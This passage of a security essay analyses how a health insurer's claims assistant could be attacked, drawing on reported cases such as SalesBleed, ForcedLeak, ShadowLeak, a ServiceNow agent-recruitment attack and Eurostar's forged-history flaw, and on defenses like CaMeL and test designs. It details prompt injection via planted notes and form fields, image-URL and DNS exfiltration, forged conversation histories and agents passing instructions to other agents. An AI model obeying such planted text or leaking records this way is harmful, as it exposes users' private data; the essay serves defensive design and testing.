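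An attacker can also plant one text for many readers, like the billing footer described earlier. Suppose a chain of clinics adds a footer to 10,000 patients' notes, and each patient asks the assistant about the visit once. If the average chance of a leak is 0.1% per reading, the expected number of leaks is 10, but a text that works once tends to keep working. If one footer in 200 works, and it works on 20% of patients, the average is still 0.1%, but 199 footers would leak nothing and the other would expose about 2,000 patients. The employee who practiced on her own claim can find the working footer before she sends it to anyone.

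The reply holds better for an outsider without an account. If he gets a line into a clinic's note, he learns that it worked only when a member's browser contacts his server. Silence might mean that the model ignored the text, that the chat page blocked the image, or that no member asked about the visit. He would improve slowly, because silence gives him even less information than the plain yes or no that led the search attack to add ratings.

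Detection also helps the insurer. Notes arrive under a clinic's name and stay in the records, so once the security team finds one bad footer, it can search for every copy. But somebody has to find the first one, and a member who gets the right price with a blank square underneath has little reason to complain.

A dishonest member signs in under her own name, so the insurer can count how often her conversations lead to tool calls for other people's records. But if each attempt takes three tool calls, the limit of 600 calls a day in the earlier example would still allow her 200 attempts a day.

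A persistent attacker may need very few attempts. *A red team study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested direct attacks, in which a language model acted as the user and tried to get harmful answers. Disguising a request in fixed ways had almost stopped working, but adaptive attacks did better. The strongest method succeeded for 11.5% of the harmful goals against Opus 4.8 and at worst 6.1% against Fable 5. The successes came within the first one or two rewrites, too soon for most monitoring to detect a pattern. Those attacks sought dangerous content, so the percentages may not carry over to an ordinary request, such as one for a husband's medical bill.

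### Adaptive tests on record-lookup tools

A test could settle the factual part of the disagreement. Testers would build a copy of the claims assistant with fake members, then give attackers a large budget and the single goal of getting another member's canary record into a tool result, an answer or a request to an outside server. Software can detect the canary, so the test doesn't need a model as judge, which Nasr and colleagues found unreliable. In their test of StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, so the higher scores weren't evidence of how well the defense worked.

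To find out whether attackers need to know how the agent is set up, the testers could compare three groups of attackers. The first would see the system prompt, the tools and every tool call. The second would see only what a member sees in the chat. The third would practice on a different agent, with other tool names and another system prompt, and then have one attempt at the insurer's copy. If the third group did nearly as well as the first, keeping the setup secret would offer little protection.

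Each condition needs both a malicious note writer and a dishonest member, and both human and automated attackers. The test should also include whatever older model answers when a filter triggers. Results should be listed by scenario, at 1, 15 and 200 attempts, because an average could hide a single task that always fails. The number of runs needed depends on the smallest attack success rate the insurer cares about. A successful attack would show that this version of the agent is vulnerable. A failed attack would be weaker evidence, since an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues write.

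To measure the risk of detection as well, the insurer's security team would watch the copy's logs without knowing when the attacks begin, and the testers would record the attempt at which the team noticed. If attackers typically needed 40 attempts to succeed and the team caught them by the tenth, the model's resistance, though incomplete, would usually give the team enough time to stop them. If attackers typically needed only two attempts, the team would probably notice too late.

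## Are credentials limited to the user enough?

Repeated attempts help an attacker much less when the agent can access only what the user can. If the data API checks a user-scoped credential on every request, a dishonest member will see only her own claims, whether she sends 200 messages or 200,000.

The key controls which records a conversation can reach, but not where the records go afterwards or who wrote the text the agent reads. An instruction planted in a clinic's note can therefore still make the agent leak the asking member's records. The key gives little protection when the user is a call-center worker who can open any member's file. It doesn't cover a service that many users' conversations share, and it can't stop one agent from passing a planted instruction to another agent that works for someone with more access. Since 2025, researchers have demonstrated all of these problems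 on widely used products.

### SalesBleed

Companies keep customer and sales records in Salesforce, and its Agentforce product lets staff use AI agents on those records. In September 2026 Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, published an attack on Agentforce that it named SalesBleed.

The attack began with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that puts a form on a company's public website and stores each submission among its "leads", records of possible customers. Anyone could fill in the form, and the attacker submitted one with instructions hidden in its text.

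The attacker never signed in, and the planted text took effect only when an employee made the ordinary request that Agentforce process a new lead. The agent treated the text as part of its task and queried other records. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a report in Russian, that the agent could read whatever the employee's own rights allowed. In the demonstration, it collected company names, deal sizes and email addresses, put them into the address of an image, and included the image in its reply. The employee's browser then tried to load the image without the employee clicking on anything. Infosecurity Magazine describes the leak as DNS-based, so the data left in the name lookup for the image's address.

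Every access check worked as intended, because the employee was allowed to read those accounts and the agent used the employee's rights. Zenity's researchers pointed out that the attacker could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach.

Salesforce did have a control on outgoing data, called Trusted URLs, which is supposed to block links and images from domains that the customer hasn't approved. But it mishandled some domain endings and special characters, so the attacker's address got through. According to Antipov, Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content after the request carrying the data had gone out.

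The researchers found two more problems in Slack. Slack automatically fetches a linked page to build a preview, so a link in a message was enough to leak data. The agent could also post replies in Slack discussions without asking anyone and without clearly showing who had prompted them, which would let an outsider send phishing messages under a trusted name.

The planted lead also stayed in the table after the attack had worked. Each later employee request that involved it could trigger the instruction again, without the attacker doing anything more.

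Zenity reported the problems to Salesforce on June 1, and Salesforce fixed the hole in Trusted URLs on August 18. By September 21 Zenity had confirmed that the whole chain no longer worked. Risky actions in Slack now need the user's confirmation by default.

### ForcedLeak, a year earlier

Salesforce had already repaired a very similar flaw, ForcedLeak, which Noma Security disclosed in September 2025. That attack used the same web form and also hid its instructions in a lead. According to The Hacker News (2025), Agentforce carried out the hidden request along with the employee's and sent data out through an image address. The list of approved domains still included an expired one that anyone could buy for as little as $5.

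The flaw had a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Salesforce took back the expired domain and enforced Trusted URLs, which SalesBleed bypassed a year later. The fix restricted where data could go, but the agent could still mistake a lead's text for instructions, so the next researchers only had to find a fault in the URL filter.

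The method predates both cases. Zenity traces it to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used an injected instruction to make a Bing agent leak data through an image. In June 2025, Aim Labs showed with EchoLeak that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data in much the same way.

### Theft of one person's own data

The employees in the Salesforce attacks could see a great deal of data, but an attack can be worthwhile even when the user can see only her own records. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) summarizes a case that the security company Radware found. An attacker sent a user an email with instructions in tiny or white-on-white text, and when ChatGPT's research agent read the inbox for the user, it leaked the user's messages. OpenAI patched the flaw in early August 2025.

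*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that used a malicious document. When a user asked Microsoft's Copilot about the document, the attacker gained a two-way connection to that user's chat session and could send prompts, read the replies and choose what to ask next. Outside attackers are usually at a disadvantage because they have to revise a planted text without seeing how the agent responded. With a connection like this, one success gives the attacker all the feedback that a signed-in user would have.

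The insurer's equivalent is the clinic's note, described earlier, that makes the assistant leak the diagnosis of the member it is answering.

### A channel between accounts

In September 2026 the security group Check Point Research showed how data could pass between two ChatGPT accounts that should have had no contact. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment set up for one account. To avoid giving containers direct internet access, OpenAI had them fetch packages from an internal service when they needed to install software.

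Containers couldn't reach one another, but they could all reach that service. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials in each container could also change the labels on stored packages, although the containers only needed to download the packages. The researchers wrote a label from one account and read it from another. They could also split larger amounts of data across several labels and reassemble it in the second account.

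The attacker still needed a way into the victim's session, such as a shared conversation, a custom version of ChatGPT, or a prompt the victim copied. This entry point contained an instruction to check the labels for commands. The next time the victim sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and also carried out the hidden command. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that, in the demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the data where the attacker's session could collect it. According to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*, the only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" notice. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service.

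The company had already dealt with a leak from the same environment. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) describes how a single malicious prompt sent a user's messages and uploaded files from the container to the public internet.

Supporters of permissions as the main defense could fairly call the September flaw a permissions failure, since a container that could only download packages could not have written labels. But the permission at fault was for the package service. The victim's Gmail connection was correctly limited to the victim's own mail, so an owner who reviewed only the credentials for private records would have missed the problem.

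The insurer could create such a channel without running any code. To save time, its programmers might cache the results of search_notes by search text alone. A member who searches for "blood test" could then get the notes of an earlier member who made the same search, without a new request to the data API.

### When one agent recruits another

ServiceNow's agents run by default with the rights of the person who started the conversation, as they would with a user-scoped credential. This helped the attacker in the agent-to-agent attack mentioned earlier, which AppOmni published in November 2025.

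Aaron Costello, who also found BodySnatcher, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents where only an administrator could use them. One summarized and categorized support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then created an ordinary user, who could file tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket. In its description, he instructed any agent that read it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.

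When the administrator asked for help with the new ticket, the first agent recruited the second. The second agent opened the restricted ticket with the administrator's rights and copied its description into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email out record contents.

This was possible because ServiceNow, by default, put agents that shared a chat channel on the same team and allowed them to find one another, often without the customer realizing it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello calling the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". This is harder to fix than a bug because no patch is coming and customers have to change the settings themselves.

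AppOmni recommends splitting agents into teams that each do one job, and requiring a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email. Approval would work better here than in the BodySnatcher attack, where the attacker gave the approval himself. Here the request would go to the administrator, who doesn't want to copy one ticket into another and might notice the unexpected request.

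The insurer has one agent now but may add more. A common next step is to let the assistant pass difficult questions, with a summary of the conversation, to a second agent used by call-center staff. If an instruction in a clinic's note gets into that summary, it will be read by an agent whose credentials give access to many members' files.

### Closing the ways out

All of these thefts needed a route for the data to leave. Willison argues that this route is generally the easiest of the three conditions for data theft to remove. A company can't easily run a claims assistant that reads no claims, but it can stop the chat page from contacting outside servers.

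One method is to replace every untrusted address in the agent's output with a fixed placeholder before the answer reaches the page. PromptArmor, a security firm, explains that the browser then has no image to request and the user has no link to click. The method works only if the filter recognizes every untrusted address, and Salesforce's did not. Willison's objection to partial defenses applies here too, because an attacker will look for the 1% of cases that a filter misses.

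The insurer can avoid most of this difficulty because its assistant doesn't need to show outside images or links. The chat page can display answers as plain text and build any link itself, for example from a claim number to the matching page on the insurer's site, so the programmers don't have to separate good addresses from bad ones. The mobile app and any other program that displays the assistant's answers must handle them the same way, since a link that is harmless on the web page could trigger an automatic preview somewhere else.

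Plain text doesn't stop every attack. A note could still lead the assistant to give member 1041 a false phone number for billing questions, and she might call it and read out her details.

### Separating the plan from the untrusted text

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), the target of the smart-home attack described earlier, addresses a different part of the problem, namely how planted text influences the agent's actions. Its planner model never receives what the tools return, while a separate reader model processes that data but can't call tools. The smart-home attack got past this separation by changing a value that the plan used, and CaMeL has another mechanism for that.

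Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of the design, which works as follows for member 1041's question about her last visit:

1. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It lists her claims, takes those with the latest date, searches for their notes, asks the reader which claim covers the visit itself, and reports the amount.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.
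3. The reader gets the clinic's note and returns only what the program asked for, in this case a claim number.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the owner's policies and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction in the clinic's note can make the reader return the wrong claim number, so the member might hear $45 when the right answer is $180. The instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished the program before the note was opened.

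In a case like ServiceNow's, the restricted ticket's contents would carry a label listing who may read them. An owner could then write a policy that blocks copying them into a ticket that anyone else can open, whichever agent asked and however the request was worded. An ordinary permission check covers only whether the administrator may read one ticket and write to the other.

The reader limits what gets into the answer only when the program requests something narrow. If the member asks what the doctor wrote, the program has to display text from the note, and her protection then depends on how the chat page handles images and links.

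### What the separation costs

A planner that can't see results can't adjust to them and has to write code for data it has never seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL agents performed reasonably well. They consider this a small task that an owner does once.

On AssetOpsBench, a test in which a coordinating agent delegates multi-step professional tasks to four specialist agents, putting CaMeL on every agent still lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on its labels, so the loss comes from separating the planner and reader. Strict policies could increase it by blocking legitimate calls.

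One experiment tested the benefit of dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with malicious instructions planted in the tool results. The average attack success rate across 949 attack scenarios per model fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 24.6% to 0.4%, while Fable 5 started at 1.5% and GPT-5.5 at zero.

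On those numbers, a company using a current model would give up more than a tenth of its completed tasks to prevent attacks that hardly ever work in the test. The test contains only known attacks, so the researchers warn against taking GPT-5.5's zero to mean that attacks hardly ever work in general. A trained attacker can do far better, as the tests on Opus 5 showed. Better wording doesn't let an attacker add a step to CaMeL's plan, so CaMeL's advantage should grow as attackers improve.

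The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited one agent passing text to another. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent's planner never saw it, but the program the planner had written pasted the summary, including the instruction, into a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though both agents had followed CaMeL's rules.

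The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps all tool results out of the instruction channel. No attack succeeded against it in the same tests. It lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. If the insurer ever connects its assistant to a staff agent, it would need this part of the design most.

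### Two refinements, and a remaining leak

CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it, so a plan can run for some time before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a map of all the steps it could take, then uses a model checker to search the map exhaustively for a path that breaks a rule. When it finds one, the planner receives a description of the path and tries to repair the plan.

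One of its rules forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address came from untrusted text. A plan that extracts Bob's email address from a public channel and then writes to that address would fail the check before anyone read the channel. The insurer could use the same kind of rule to prevent notes from determining whose claims a plan requests. The check has to treat loops cautiously because the number of times they will run isn't known in advance, so it may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values still can't be checked until the tool call.

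*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) shows that some information escapes CaMeL's labels. A program might change a variable only if a private fact is true. If the fact is false, the code that makes the change never runs, so the variable keeps its old label, but anyone who sees that it hasn't changed learns that the fact is false. Security designers commonly tolerate a leak of one yes-or-no answer per run. Some private facts in medical records are a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether a member has had a particular test, so the insurer would need to check for programs that leak information this way.

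### How much scoping reduces the loss

The strongest reply to all these cases is that the user-scoped credential still provided most of the protection, because a tricked agent exposes only the records of the member who is asking. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* makes a similar point about Check Point's attack, where the loss depended on what the victim's session could already reach.

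How much scoping reduces the loss depends on the attack. In the earlier example, a billing footer works on 2,000 patients. With scoped keys, the attacker gets 2,000 members' records, one member's from each conversation. With a shared key, if the agent makes up to 20 tool calls in a conversation and each returns one member's claims, the attacker could get 40,000 members' records. Scoping cuts the loss by up to a factor of 20, far less than the ratio of two million to one suggests. It also prevents the attacker from choosing the victims, which matters a great deal to someone whose neighbor or former husband wants her records.

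When the user is a staff member, limiting credentials to that user may barely reduce the number of records an attacker can reach. A call-center worker's key may open every member's file. Even with a limit of 600 tool calls a day, an attacker could use one planted note to collect up to 600 members' records through one worker. The insurer can narrow that key too. When a caller identifies herself, the call-center software opens a case for her, and the authorization server can issue a token that covers only that case. The worker can open another case for the next caller, but a note in the first caller's file can't make the agent open one. This works less well for jobs like those of Salesforce's users, who may need to compare many accounts in one question.

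Scoping is therefore worth having in every design, and it is enough by itself only when the data has nowhere else to go.

### Testing what the key leaves open

A model's refusal can hide a faulty chat page, just as it can hide an open API. To get around this, a tester can replace the model on the test copy with a small program that returns prepared answers. Those answers contain images and links that point to a domain the tester controls, written in many forms, including odd domain endings and special characters. The page passes only if neither the tester's server nor the domain's DNS server records a request. The tester shouldn't rely on the screen, since Agentforce could report a block after the data had gone. If the insurer keeps a list of approved domains, the tester also checks that the insurer still owns or trusts each one.

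The tester then puts the real model back and plants a harmless instruction in a fake member's note, telling the model to put that member's own canary value in an outside address. This shows how often the full chain works. The tester should repeat the test in later conversations, because the model could follow the stored instruction any time it reads the note.

To test for channels between accounts, the tester can copy Check Point's method. One fake member's conversation writes a unique marker to everything it can reach, such as saved searches, uploaded files and the agent's memory. A second member's conversation then looks for the marker. The tester also has both members search for the same words and checks that neither gets the other's notes.

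If the assistant passes work to another agent, the tester plants the instruction in a member's note, triggers the handover and reads the second agent's tool calls. Any call that the staff member's request didn't require is a finding, even if the data API correctly allowed it.

These tests also give the insurer most of what it needs to decide how much protection to add. If the prepared answers trigger no outside requests, no marker crosses between accounts and every key opens only one member's file, planted notes can do little more than give a member wrong information, which CaMeL's reader doesn't prevent either. A design like CaMeL would then be hard to justify. It is much easier to justify if staff keys open thousands of files, or if the insurer adds a tool that sends messages, because the agent then has a legitimate way to move data that the insurer can't simply switch off.

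The insurer could measure the loss in accuracy by running the 500 past questions from the permissions test through both designs and comparing the share answered correctly. A sample of that size would clearly show a fall of 13 points, the average for the two strongest models on AssetOpsBench, but a fall of one or two points could be chance. The loss may well be smaller than on AssetOpsBench because the assistant's tasks are much simpler. Most questions about claims need the same few tool calls in the same order, so the planner would seldom have to guess what the data will look like.

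## Does a test through the chat window hold for the API?

The insurer's chat page sends each message to the agent API, so a tester who types into the page is also testing the API, but only with requests that the page can produce. An attack that works from the page will usually work from a script too, because the script can send the same request. The script can also send requests that the page never sends, and it receives the API's whole reply, including any parts that the page hides, so an attack that fails on the page may still succeed through the API. Some faults exist only on the page, because they happen when the browser displays an answer.

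### Where the surfaces differ

| What differs | On the chat page | Through the agent API | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The page sends what the member and the assistant wrote | The caller can send any history the API accepts | The model acts on messages that nobody sent |
| System prompt | The harness supplies it | The caller may be able to add to it or replace it | The insurer's rules lose their priority |
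| Filters | Some may run in the browser | Only filters on the server run | An attack that the page blocks gets through |
| Model | Whichever model the insurer assigns to chat | Possibly another model or version | One surface is easier to attack |
| Identity | The member's sign-in | A token, or a partner's key and a member number | A caller names someone else |
| Output | Text, links and images, as the page displays them | Raw text, perhaps with tool calls and their results | The page loads an outside address, or the API returns data that the page hides |

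If the harness does the same work on the server for every caller, most of these differences disappear. But programmers who think only of the chat page can easily leave some of that work to the page.

### Who supplies the conversation history

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to contain the whole conversation (Hackaday, 2026). When member 1041 follows her first question with "and the visit before that?", the model can answer only if its input includes the earlier exchange. The insurer can store the conversation on its own server, so that the page sends only the new message and a conversation number. Alternatively, the page can keep the conversation and send all of it every time, which gives the member control over the record of what the assistant told her.

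Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that add an AI chatbot to a website. Eight of them, which ran on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had altered it, so a visitor could forge messages from the assistant. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages.

Training a model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's doesn't help against forged messages, because the attacker chooses each message's role label. On 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, the researchers asked each chatbot for its system prompt, and 1% revealed it. With a forged system message in the history, 56% did, and with a forged assistant message, 55% did.

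A controlled experiment is closer to the insurer's case because it involved a tool. The researchers built a shop assistant that could post notifications in a company's internal chat, and tried to make it post a malicious link for all the staff to see. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack failed in all 30 attempts when the instructions came in an ordinary user message, but succeeded in all 30 when the same kind of instructions came in a forged assistant message. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, both forms succeeded every time. Firmer system prompts reduced other kinds of attack but did not stop this one.

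Both models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The Claude result still shows how testing only through the chat window can mislead, because a tester who did that would have recorded 0 successes out of 30. Website owners were also unlikely to notice the attack, since none of the eight plugins displayed the forged messages in its dashboard. After the researchers reported the flaw, the maker of the most popular plugin fixed it. The second most popular plugin began logging a warning but remained vulnerable.

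At the insurer, a dishonest member could invent an earlier exchange in which the assistant confirmed that her husband had authorized her to see his claims. She could also add a fake clinic note to the history as a tool result. That would let her practice an indirect injection on the live agent without leaving anything in the insurer's records for the security team to find.

Storing the history on the server prevents both. If the page has to hold the history, the server can sign it, as the authorization server signs tokens. The signature should cover the whole conversation and the member it belongs to. Otherwise someone could drop messages or add genuine ones from another conversation.

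### Eurostar

The train operator Eurostar used signatures, but its chatbot was still open to edited histories. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners tested the bot under Eurostar's program for reporting vulnerabilities, and Pen Test Partners published the findings in December 2025. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes Donald's account at length.

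Eurostar's server checked each new message for forbidden content and signed the ones that passed. The page sent the full conversation with every message, but the server verified the signature only on the latest one. The attack took three steps:

1. Donald sent a harmless latest message, which passed the check and received a valid signature.
2. In the same request, he replaced the text of an earlier message with instructions that the check would have refused.
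3. The server verified the latest message and passed the entire history to the model, which treated the altered message as part of the conversation.

Donald used this to make the model reveal its name and its system prompt. The instructions would have failed if he had typed them into the chat window, because each would have been the latest message when the server checked it. Verifying the older signatures too would have fixed the vulnerability.

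Donald found two more weaknesses. The system prompt told the model to write its answers in HTML, and the page displayed them without removing dangerous code, so he could make the model return code that ran in his own browser. The server also accepted made-up conversation and message IDs. If Eurostar stored conversations under those IDs and showed them again, an attacker's code might have run in another customer's chat, but Donald didn't test that.

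Willing reported that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but Donald wrote that the testers still didn't know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

### Was it a vulnerability?

D'Angelo, who also analyzed the Lilli attack, thinks that most of the Eurostar findings were not vulnerabilities. He counts something as a vulnerability only if an attacker crosses a security boundary and someone demonstrates harm. He argues that getting past the content check on a public help bot with no tools only lets a user steer the model with different text, which anyone can do to any language model. He points out that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its consumer apps, so revealing one isn't harmful in itself. The code ran only in the tester's own browser, and bug bounty programs usually exclude flaws of that type.

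The case would have been different, he argues, if Donald had read another customer's bookings, changed one, or run code in someone else's session.

The known facts support him on actual harm. City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that customer information stayed behind a login, and TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to its customer database. But the lack of a leak doesn't show that customers' conversations were properly separated. Nobody checked, because, as D'Angelo notes, trying to reach other customers' data would have been outside the permitted scope.

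D'Angelo's objection also depends on the bot having no access to sensitive data. The claims assistant can fetch medical bills, so an insurer that uses a shared service credential should treat an edited conversation history as a serious flaw. An insurer whose credentials reach only the current user's records could fairly treat it as a minor bug.

The conversation numbers matter under either design. A stored conversation contains the bills the assistant discussed, so it is itself a private record. The server that holds it has to check that the caller owns it, even if the data API behind the agent checks every claim correctly. A tester can cover this in the two-account test by having member A request one of member B's conversations.

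### System prompts, filters and models

An agent API sometimes lets callers send their own instructions. For example, an insurer might let an employer's benefits site add text to the system prompt to get shorter answers. If every caller can do this, a member with a script can write instructions that have the same rank as the rule limiting the assistant to her own claims. You wouldn't find this by testing through the chat page, because the page never uses the option. The harness can avoid the problem by offering a fixed list of preferences, such as "short" or "long", and writing the prompt itself.

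A filter that runs in the browser doesn't apply to a script that calls the API directly. A filter that runs on the server may cover only some addresses or check only the latest message, as Eurostar's did. Some products stop an answer partway through when a filter flags it. If the web page is what stops it, a script still receives the rest of the answer.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from McGill University, found that Meta's chatbot produced the requested harmful content in only 5% of attacks, and that a filter cut off 87% of the conversations. Meta offered no public API for the chatbot at the time, so the researchers couldn't measure how it would behave without the filter. If an insurer's chat page owed its good results to a similar filter, those results wouldn't apply to a mobile app that bypassed it.

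The model behind the page can also change without notice. During the same audit, ChatGPT's free app mostly used a smaller model than the one the researchers reached through the API, and sometimes started a conversation on a stronger model before switching. An insurer could also switch models to save money at busy times, so the tester should record which model answered each attempt.

### Who the caller is

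Members sign in before using the chat page, so a chat test covers only that page's identity check. Other ways into the agent may rely on weaker proof of identity, as ServiceNow's did when it accepted an email address.

Email is another example. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, who earned more than $50,000 in rewards by testing companies' customer-service chatbots. He forged the sender's address on a message so that a chatbot treated him as a genuine customer, and he could then get it to send a phishing email from the company's own address.

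If the insurer later lets members email questions to the assistant, the sender's address will not prove who wrote the message. The harness would need to require a sign-in before requesting a token for member 1041. A test that passed on the signed-in page wouldn't reveal that this step was missing.

### What the page displays and what the API returns

A script that calls the agent API receives image and link addresses as plain text and doesn't load them. A tester who uses only the API can therefore miss a leak through the chat page, unless the script searches the answers for addresses.

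The chat page can also introduce faults unrelated to the model's resistance. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) describes a flaw, now fixed, in which malicious shared links could run code in a signed-in user's session and read private conversations. The same site's *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview that let chat data out despite a protective setting. API tests of the model could not have found either flaw.

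Code that runs only in the attacker's own browser becomes more serious when someone else opens the same conversation. At the insurer, a call-center worker might read a member's transcript on a staff page, where the code could act with the worker's access to many members' files. Quarkslab, a security company, describes a penetration test that began with a chatbot that could include images in its answers. The testers combined flaws in the AI with ordinary web flaws to gain administrator access. D'Angelo did not find a similar chain of flaws at Eurostar.

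A chat test misses data that the API sends but the page doesn't display. The most popular plugin that Kaya and colleagues studied exposed tool calls in its web traffic, including the arguments and the raw results before the model had processed them. A visitor could read these with the browser's developer tools.

Returning raw tool results through the API would be a serious fault in the claims assistant. If the agent fetched B's claims and then refused on the page to show them, member A would still get them in the API's reply. Even when the agent fetches only her own records, the reply might include fields from get_member that the answer didn't need. The API should return only the final answer, and the tester should search every reply for canary values, whatever the page shows.

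### Data in a tool call's arguments

A refusal in chat can also hide a leak in the tool call. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, studied six programming assistants, including Cursor and Claude Code. Models that refuse a direct request for their hidden instructions may still copy them into a tool call if one of the tool's required fields appears to need them. The researchers call this ToolLeak and suggest that training to refuse such requests has less effect because the model treats the task as filling in a form.

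In 18 of 25 combinations of assistant and model, the attack recovered more of the hidden text than the other methods tested. It recovered some of it from every assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Grok 4.

The claims assistant meets only some of the conditions for the attack. Its input contains private text, and search_notes has a free-text field. But the attacker must also control a tool that the agent uses and be able to read what the model sends to it. The insurer wrote all three tools, so a member can't add one designed to extract the system prompt.

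Two changes would bring the insurer closer to that situation. If an outside company ran the search over clinics' notes, that company would receive whatever the model typed into the search field. If the agent API returned raw tool calls, a member could read their arguments. An attacker could then plant an instruction to include a diagnosis in a search, and the model might follow it even if it wouldn't repeat the diagnosis in an answer.

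A tester should check which tools the model called and also search the arguments in the harness's log for canary values, because even a permitted call can contain text that the model would refuse to write in its reply.

### What direct comparisons have found

Three studies compared AI companies' chat products with the APIs they offer developers for building software. This isn't quite the same as comparing the insurer's page with its agent API.

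In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the web and the API during one week of October 2025. Judges compared each web answer with its API counterpart and decided which was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or cautious. GPT-4o, one of the judges, rated the web answer as more moderated in 18% of pairs for each product, and the API answer as more moderated in 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. It rated the rest as equal.

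These differences are small for 100 pairs. If neither surface were stricter, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47% of the time. The researchers collected only one answer per surface for each statement, so they couldn't measure how much answers to the same statement vary on a single surface.

The judges also disagreed. Claude Haiku rated ChatGPT's web answer more moderated in 78% of pairs, but the human judges did in only 3%. Agreement on moderation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.04 to 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A separate classifier scored each answer on its own and rated Gemini's API more moderated than its website, at 89% against 78%. The study is reasonable evidence that the surfaces can give different answers, but weak evidence of how much stricter the web is.

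The McGill audit used attacks. An AI attacker held conversations of up to 20 turns with each product, starting from an innocent topic and working toward one of ten harmful goals. Another model scored the replies. Each product and surface received 60 valid attacks in English and French, 420 in all:

| Product | Success through the API | Success in the app | Model through the API | Model in the app |
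|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% | None | Not stated |

The gap for ChatGPT is probably too large to be chance, but Steel and colleagues can't tell whether it comes from the app's protections or from the different models. The gap for Gemini could easily be chance. Only Claude ran the same model on both surfaces. Attacks on it succeeded in 1 of 60 conversations through the API and 4 of 60 in the app, too few successes to compare the two. The researchers also reached the APIs through a broker, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and its handling of the requests might have affected the results.

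In 27% of the combinations of product, surface, language and goal, repeated attempts at the same attack sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A tester who tried each attack once in the chat window and once through the API would therefore find differences even if the two surfaces were identical.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tried harder to hold the model constant. They used API versions that OpenAI provides to match the models in ChatGPT, and ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which another model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions. Student graders marked how often ChatGPT encouraged or discouraged the user's beliefs. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behavior through the API as in chat. GPT-5 did slightly worse in chat, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

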